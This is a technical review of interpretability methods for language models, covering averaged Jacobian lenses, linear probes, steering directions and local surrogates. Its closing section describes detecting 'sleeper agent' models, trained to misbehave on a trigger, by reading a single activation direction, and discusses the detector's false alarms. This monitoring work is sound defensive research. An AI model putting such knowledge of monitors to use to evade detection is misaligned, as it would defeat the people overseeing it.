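Suppose that increasing an activation raises a token's score by 1 in 70 per cent of contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other 30 per cent. The average effect is 0.4, which is too small by 0.6 in most contexts and has the wrong sign in the rest. If the split were even, the average would be zero, and the lens would miss a direction that always has a strong effect.

An effect of 0.4 in every context would give the same average. The standard deviation would distinguish the two cases, since it is 0 when the effect is constant and 0.92 in the 70–30 case. A few extreme contexts can also produce a similar average. If the effect is 0.01 in 99 contexts and 40 in one, the average is 0.41.

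Extreme values do occur in language models. Gurnee and colleagues note that the Jacobians they average are sometimes heavy-tailed, although using medians instead of means barely changed their results. In the GPT-2 replication, leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the correct token's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that a small share of position pairs accounted for most of the squared size of the Jacobians in Qwen3-8B. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to a close neighbour. Others involved a few positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones. Averaging only the strongest 20 per cent of pairs raised the number of places where a relevant intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens from 18.7 to 22.1 per prompt.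 Keeping only the strongest 1 per cent lowered it to 16.5, so the weaker pairs also contained useful information.

An average can also have a different structure from the matrices that went into it. Suppose one matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and another does the reverse. Each matrix scales one coordinate 100 times as much as the other. Their average multiplies both coordinates by 5.05, so it scales every direction equally. Ostrow and colleagues give a version of this example for any number of dimensions.

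They also compared the average Jacobian with individual ones in four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each model they computed 768 Jacobians, from the middle layer to the last, on texts that included recipes, computer code and Wikipedia articles in six languages. The average's singular values and directions were far from those of the individual Jacobians. But these Jacobians measured only the effect on the next position. The full lens also includes the effect on the same position, where the residual stream contributes an identity matrix in every context. The full average may therefore be more typical of the individual Jacobians than this comparison suggests.

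An average can be unlike every individual Jacobian and still contain stable information. Murphy and Brostow compared how the lens vectors of 1,456 words are arranged in 23 language models from five families. They used a similarity score that is 1 for matching arrangements and about 0 for unrelated ones. For models from different families, the score rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. It fell to 0.002 when they shuffled the words, so noise could not produce such agreement. Much of the agreement comes from the unembedding matrices, which scored 0.64 without any Jacobian.

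The angles between lens vectors also depend on the choice of coordinates. For instance, the angle between the lens vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 45 degrees. If we measure the second coordinate of the activations in units half as large, its values double and the second lens vector becomes (1, 0.5). The angle falls to about 27 degrees, although the predicted effect of every intervention stays the same.

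### Size, steadiness and consistency

Ostrow and colleagues explain which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they write the length of its average effect as a product:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a, is the average size of the effect over all contexts and later positions. The second, ρ_τ, is the fraction that remains after averaging over later positions within each context. The third, ρ_c, is the fraction that remains after averaging over contexts. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1.

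Suppose a change has an effect of 1 on the next position and −0.5 on the one after. The average size is 0.75, but the average effect is 0.25, so ρ_τ is 1/3. If both signs flip in 30 per cent of contexts, ρ_c is 0.4. Multiplying the average size by ρ_τ and ρ_c gives 0.1, less than a seventh of the average size.

The formula holds for any network, because each factor's denominator cancels the previous factor's numerator. The lens therefore gives most weight to directions whose effects are large, steady across positions and consistent across contexts. A token's lens vector mixes several such directions, according to how strongly each one affects that token.

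The first factor connects the lens to the theory of Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly small disturbances grow in a dynamical system over unlimited time. For a model with finitely many layers, the counterpart is the growth rate per layer described earlier, called the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. Ostrow and colleagues treat depth as time and token position as space, so a feature such as a document's topic would change slowly in space, while a word's grammatical category would change quickly.

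The size of a direction's effect does not indicate how much activations normally vary along it, so a small share of the variance is not evidence that a direction is unimportant. Suppose one direction always has the same effect, while a second has an effect of the same size but random sign. The second effect averages to zero, so the lens selects the first direction. That direction has about 1 per cent of the variance if the variances along the two directions are 0.01 and 1, and 99 per cent if they are 99 and 1. Ostrow and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the selected directions may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. This result fits the finding by Gurnee and colleagues that combinations of a few lens vectors never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations.

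### A test with hidden states

Ostrow and colleagues tested their theory on a hidden Markov model, a random process whose visible tokens depend on hidden states. Three hidden states moved independently around rings. At each step, a state either continued its regular movement or jumped to a random place. Only some tokens revealed the states, so a good predictor had to remember earlier tokens. For this process, the researchers could calculate the best possible predictor and its average Jacobian exactly.

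They then trained two-layer transformers on the same task and varied one factor at a time:

| Factor | What differed between the three hidden states | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Probability of continuing instead of jumping | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 |
| Steadiness | Steps per move around a ring of eight places | 0, 2, 4 |
| Consistency | Average of a sign, +1 or −1, that decides how to read the token | 0, 0.75, 1 |

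The theory predicts the order in which the hidden states appear among the lens's strongest directions. For example, suppose two states continue with probability 0.9 and tokens reveal them half the time. One stays in place, while the other moves halfway around its ring at every step, so its effect alternates in sign. By the theory's formula, the lens should give the moving state only 38 per cent as much weight as the stationary one.

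The predicted order was correct in every training run when the researchers varied size, and in all but one run at one layer when they varied steadiness. It was also correct for consistency, though less clearly. The least consistent state had a consistency of 0 in the best possible predictor, but a much higher consistency in the transformers.

A more demanding test was to predict the continuation probability at which two states would swap places in the order. The prediction was exact for the best possible predictor and off by up to about 0.07 for the transformer. These results support the theory in small models trained on an easy task, but they do not show that concepts such as "spider" stand out in Claude for the same reasons.

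### Is the average Jacobian a regression?

Yan and colleagues offer another explanation, based on a result called Stein's lemma. Linear regression finds the straight-line rule that best predicts an output f(h) from h across a whole dataset. If h follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve, in any number of dimensions), the lemma states that

average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The covariance expression on the right-hand side is the matrix of regression coefficients. The Jacobian lens would then give the best linear prediction of the model's present and future final states.

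The proof uses integration by parts to turn the average slope of f into an average of f multiplied by the relative slope of the probability density. For a Gaussian, that relative slope is proportional to the distance from the mean, so the second average is proportional to the covariance of x and f(x). For f(x) = x³ and a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the regression coefficient are both 3.

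Outliers can make the average slope very different from the regression coefficient. Suppose x is close to 1 or −1 in 99 per cent of cases and close to 10 or −10 in the rest, with both signs equally likely. The average slope of x³ is then about 6, but the regression coefficient is about 51. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are more like this example, because transformers have heavy-tailed features and a few activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the others.

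Yan and colleagues anticipate the problem and derive an exact formula for the gap between the two matrices. They report that in Qwen3-8B this gap and the error from curvature both shrink towards the last layer, which they give as a reason the lens fails in early layers. But the formula does not guarantee that the gap is small, and unless it is, there is little reason to think of the lens as a regression.

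The lemma also assumes that the output depends only on h, but a transformer's final state depends on other positions too. The average derivative and the regression coefficient can therefore differ even when every activation is Gaussian. For example, suppose the output is h + 2c, where c is a number stored at another position, and h and c are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The derivative with respect to h is 1, but the regression coefficient is 2 because h also helps to predict c.

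### Reading a state and changing it

This difference may be an advantage. Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, argues in a collection of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues that derivatives reveal a state's current contents better than regression does. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" before it can determine whether the text will mention a sport. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny increase in the "basketball" direction, too small to trigger much new processing. Regression finds whatever tends to follow from such a state, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. This would explain why the tuned lens, which also fits a map to the model's final predictions, skips ahead to the answer.

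The argument also depends on averaging. In a question about legs, a small increase in "spider" could raise the score of "8" through later layers that are already active, and the Jacobian for that prompt would include this effect. Most texts that mention spiders do not ask about legs, so the effect largely disappears from the average. Averaging hides such context-dependent effects, which here helps separate the intermediate concept from the answer.

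Nanda and two students repeated several of Anthropic's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging the Jacobian over only 25 sequences. He thinks the lens is useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and he expects its errors to matter more for interventions than for reading.

For example, suppose a model represents a concept with a strength of 10 along some direction, and the lens vector, scaled to length 1, has a cosine of 0.8 with that direction. The readout gives 8 instead of 10, which may still rank the right word first. But removing the lens vector's component from the state leaves 3.6 of the original 10 and adds a disturbance of 4.8 in an unrelated direction. Removing the concept completely would require subtracting 12.5 units of the lens vector instead of 8, which would increase the disturbance to 7.5.

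Errors like these could explain why some swaps failed, and why more swaps succeeded when Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength. A failed swap is weak evidence that a model does not use a concept, since the lens vector may be inaccurate.

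## Does a linear probe say anything about local behaviour?

A linear probe can show that a property is readable from a network's activations, but it gives little information about how the output would respond if those activations changed. Researchers fit the probe to labels across a whole dataset without using the network's derivatives, so the theorems and error bounds discussed so far do not apply to it. In some recent experiments, the direction of the most accurate probe had almost no effect on the output. Probes can still be very good detectors, because detecting a property does not require knowing how the network produces its output.

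### How researchers train a probe

Researchers run the network on many labelled inputs and save the activation h at one layer and position each time. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b predicts the label y. For a numerical label, such as a year of birth, they usually minimise

Σ (w · h + b − y)² + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the examples. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares. A positive λ penalises large weights and gives ridge regression. For a yes-or-no label, researchers usually fit a logistic regression, which turns w · h + b into a probability.

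Fitting the probe doesn't use the layers after h. If we replaced them with random ones, the probe would stay the same, but the Jacobian from h to the output would change. A probe also has the same weights at every operating point. A regression on the network's own output can match the average Jacobian under the conditions of Stein's lemma, but a probe's labels usually describe the input rather than the network's response.

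### Linear readability depends on the coordinates

No threshold on a line can separate 0 from −1 and 1, because 0 lies between them. If we place the three points in a plane, at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), no straight line separates them either. The map

(x, y) → (x, y + x²)

moves them to (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and now the line y = 0.5 does. This map is a diffeomorphism whose inverse subtracts x² again. Since even such a smooth change of coordinates can create or destroy linear readability, no conjugacy theorem can justify a probe.

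The effect is weaker near a single point, where a smooth map is almost linear. If the outer points are at −0.01 and 0.01, the map raises them by only 0.0001, and a little noise would hide the gap. But a probe's training data usually cover a much larger region.

Linear probes often work. One likely reason is that attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying the normalised residual stream by a weight matrix, so training favours storing information in a form that a matrix can extract. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) also traces linear readability to the architecture, and notes that earlier successes with linear methods were largely descriptive and did not explain why the methods worked.

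### A probe and a Jacobian that disagree

Suppose a network's output equals its first activation, and its second activation is nearly a copy of the first. The Jacobian is (1, 0), which correctly predicts that changing the second activation alone does not change the output.

Now suppose we train a ridge probe to predict the output from both activations. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data almost equally well, but the ridge penalty favours weights with a smaller sum of squares. That sum is 1 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so the probe gives both activations nearly equal weight. If we set the second activation to zero, the probe predicts that the output will fall by about half, but the output doesn't change.

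For instance, if both activations have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and λ is a tenth of the number of examples, the weights are about 0.52 and 0.43. The probe outputs 0.95 when both activations are 1, and 0.52 when the second is 0. This mistake arises because the training data contain almost no cases where the two activations differ. A poor choice of label can't explain it, since the label is the network's own output.

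### From control tasks to interventions

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can reach high accuracy by memorising each word's label. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. They assigned each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict these labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and memorisation could account for most of its accuracy.

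High selectivity still doesn't show that later layers use the property. To test this, Yanai Elazar and others developed amnesic probing in 2021. They removed the activation's component along the probe's direction, replacing h with

h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

and measured how the network's behaviour changed. Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged behaviour does not prove the information is unused, since the network may also store it elsewhere. A positive result can mislead as well. In the example with two near-copies, removing the direction (0.5, 0.5) from the state (1, 1) sets both activations to zero, and the output falls from 1 to 0. The test correctly finds that the direction matters, but not that the second activation contributes nothing.

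Recent intervention experiments have had mixed results. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026), moving activations along probe directions raised or lowered the probability of the correct token, most strongly in the middle layers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models trained on both images and text. Probes were at least 99.9 per cent accurate at every layer of both models. Changing a single direction had the intended effect in Chameleon-7B, but even changing 16 directions together had no spatially selective effect in BAGEL.

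### Accurate probes with no effect

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, examined how the penalty λ affects a probe's causal role. They trained probes to read people's birth years from layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". To test a direction, they replaced one person's component along it with another's, then compared the model's predicted decade with the second person's true decade. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to make these swaps succeed.

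| Direction | Error in reading the year | Error after a swap | Angle to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The errors are mean squared errors, with the years scaled to variance 1 and the swap errors in squared decades. The least-squares probe read the year best, but swapping its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as making no swap. Swapping the ridge probe's direction reduced the typical error from about 3.7 decades to 2.7. Even the reference direction gave only partial control.

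The explanation involves directions along which activations hardly vary. If we use the principal components of the activations as coordinates, the probe's weight on each one is

w = c / (v + λ/n)

where v is the variance along that component, c is its covariance with the label and n is the number of examples. A component unrelated to the label still has a small covariance with it by chance. With 8,000 examples and λ = 0, the typical weight from chance alone is about 0.011 if the component has a standard deviation of 1, but about 1.1 if its standard deviation is 0.01. The penalty that Emneby and colleagues selected, λ = 10,000, reduces the second weight to about 0.00009.

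Testing on new examples can expose this problem, but not always. The least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on held-out people, while the ridge probe's error hardly changed. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the least-squares probe had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error even on held-out sequences, but steering with it had almost no effect.

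Regularisation helped in these experiments but caused the mistake in the example with two near-copies. In both cases it suppresses directions with little variance, which removes noise but also the small difference between an activation that the network uses and one that resembles it. Emneby and colleagues chose λ by its effect on the swaps, so the evidence that their ridge direction is causal comes from those interventions, not from the probe's accuracy. Their theory covers regression on numerical labels, but most probes use logistic regression.

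### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

A probe's direction can differ from the direction in which the state moves when the property changes, even with unlimited data. Suppose one activation is s + n and another is n, where s is the property of interest and n is unrelated. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers s exactly, using the second activation only to cancel n. But when s changes, the state moves along (1, 0).

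Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The range began with the difference between the average activations of the two classes, such as true and false answers. Directions further along the range corrected more for variation within each class, as the weights (1, −1) do. To compare the directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker set the steering strength so that each one changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

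The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the mean difference. Steering with the best probe had a similar effect to steering with the mean difference for sentiment, but only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect for truthfulness. Across ten layers in each model, the mean difference was closer to the best steering direction than to the best probe in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Sadeghi and Becker calculated all the directions from means and covariances, so probes trained by other methods may behave differently.

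### Features that are not single directions

Some features need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A circle lies in a plane, so a linear probe with two outputs can read it. Along the single direction that points to Monday, however, Tuesday and Sunday have the same coordinate, about 0.62 of the circle's radius.

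A probe that reads the weekday circle well may still mislead us about the points between the days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured the size of the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B at points around the circle. It had a minimum at each of the seven days and was larger in between, so moving steadily around the circle changed the output in steps. A Jacobian computed at Monday would therefore tend to underestimate the effect of moving all the way to Tuesday.

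Gupta and colleagues tested whether a point between two days can be read as a time of day. Moving activations up to halfway to the next or previous day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while moves of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Weekdays are discrete, however, so the result may not extend to features that vary continuously, such as colour.

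A model may not calculate with a circle that a probe can read from its activations. Engels and colleagues concluded from interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that these models use circles for arithmetic with days and months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a different method in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 to February.

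Networks can also store information by magnitude. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens. They then tried to change stored tokens, either by replacing a linear subspace for each position or by adding a change scaled to that position's magnitude. The table shows how often the network repeated the intended sequence after each type of intervention.

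| Units in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear subspaces | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Magnitudes | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

A simplified version with one activation shows why a linear method can fail. Let the first and second tokens each be −1 or 1, and let the state be the first plus a tenth of the second. The possible states are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1, for which the second token is −1, 1, −1 and 1. Because the second token's values alternate as the state increases, no single threshold can separate them. The network can still recover the second token by subtracting the sign of the state from the state and multiplying the remainder by 10.

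The Jacobian of this calculation is inaccurate for large changes too. It is 10 everywhere except at zero. Changing the first token from 1 to −1 lowers the state by 2, so the linearisation predicts that the recovered second token will fall by 20, but it stays the same.

### Linear structure that moves during training

Local linear structure can also change quickly while a network is training. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, studied this in the space of a network's weights, not its activations. They trained a small transformer on four tasks with sequences of digits, then on one task alone until it forgot another, and then on all four again for 100 steps. At each stage they found the few directions in weight space that best captured a task's gradients. The overlap with the directions at the start of retraining fell from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17 over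 those 100 steps.

The gradient's direction can change during gradient descent even if the curvature is constant. For the loss ½(x² + 10y²), the gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 10), which points mostly along y. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step multiplies x by 0.95 and y by 0.5. After ten steps the gradient is about (0.60, 0.01), which points almost entirely along x. The direction stays fixed only if the gradient is an eigenvector of the Hessian.

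When every update was restricted to the directions found at the start of retraining, the small transformer recovered an accuracy of only 0.10 on the forgotten task, compared with 0.30 under ordinary retraining. When small matrices added to GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 were trained, the starting directions captured about 15 per cent of the eventual change in weights, while the first ten updates captured 77 per cent. The evidence is weaker for larger models. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the apparent low-dimensional structure was indistinguishable from sampling noise.

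Weight changes shift activations. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single gradient step shifted them in a direction with a cosine of about 0.58 to the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. It therefore seems sensible to retest a probe after any further training, although these experiments did not measure how quickly a probe's direction moves.

### Surrogates fitted near one input

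A local surrogate is a simple model fitted to a network's outputs for inputs near a chosen input. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, removes random words from a text, records how the prediction changes, and fits a linear model with few nonzero coefficients. Unlike a probe, a local surrogate approximates how the network's output responds to changes in the input.

For a smooth function, the surrogate approaches the linearisation as the region shrinks. For example, x³ has slope 3 at x = 1, and a straight line fitted to its values between 1 − δ and 1 + δ has slope 3 + 0.6δ², which is 3.6 for δ = 1 and 3.006 for δ = 0.1. But a language model's answers can vary between identical queries, so noise may hide the slope in a very small region.

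Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *LAMP*, choose the size of the region by balancing these two errors. Their method asks a language model to classify a text, give a probability, and list the factors behind its answer with a weight for each. It then changes the weights slightly at random, sends them back, asks for a new probability, and fits a linear model from the weights to the probabilities. The best radius is

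δ* = (9dσ² / (n‖H‖²))^(1/(4+d))

where d is the number of factors, σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of queries and ‖H‖ measures the curvature. More curvature calls for a smaller region and more noise for a larger one. With the five factors they used, doubling the curvature shrinks the radius by about 14 per cent.

Researchers often measure a surrogate's fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate explains. For LAMP, the average R² ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 across four models and three datasets, so most of the variation remained unexplained. A surrogate can have a low R² and still make only small errors. If the probabilities vary only between 0.97 and 0.99, a constant prediction of 0.98 is never off by more than 0.01 but explains none of the variation.

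Chen and colleagues therefore also tested predictions on new texts. They had a language model rewrite each text to change the emphasis on different factors, collected new weights and probabilities, and calculated the squared difference between the surrogate's prediction and the reported probability. LAMP had smaller errors than LIME, which sometimes did worse than a naive baseline. LIME may have done worse partly because deleting words often produces a text that is not close to the original.

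This tests consistency, because the factors, weights and probabilities all come from the model's reports. A surrogate could pass even if the listed factors had no effect on the original classification, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that the factors are causes.

### What probes detect reliably

A monitor can flag dangerous inputs by recognising a state in the model, without explaining how that state arises. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly when a trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers found a direction by taking the difference between a model's average activations when questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" were answered "yes" and when they were answered "no". None of these prompts contained the trigger or the bad behaviour. Triggered inputs scored higher than normal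 ones along this direction more than 99 per cent of the time.

The direction worked as a detector whether or not it helped cause the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute its success to the large difference between triggered and normal activations, which many other directions would also have revealed. The difference may be smaller in a model whose bad behaviour was not deliberately trained.

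Probes can also remain useful in a different model. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes between model families with a linear map fitted to neutral text, the probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance performance. Mean differences, transferred in a similar way, kept 44 to 93 per cent of their steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases.

Even an accurate probe can raise many false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95 per cent of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal ones. Among a million inputs of which 100 are triggered, it would catch 95 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. It could still be useful for narrowing the inputs to examine more closely from a million to about 10,000.
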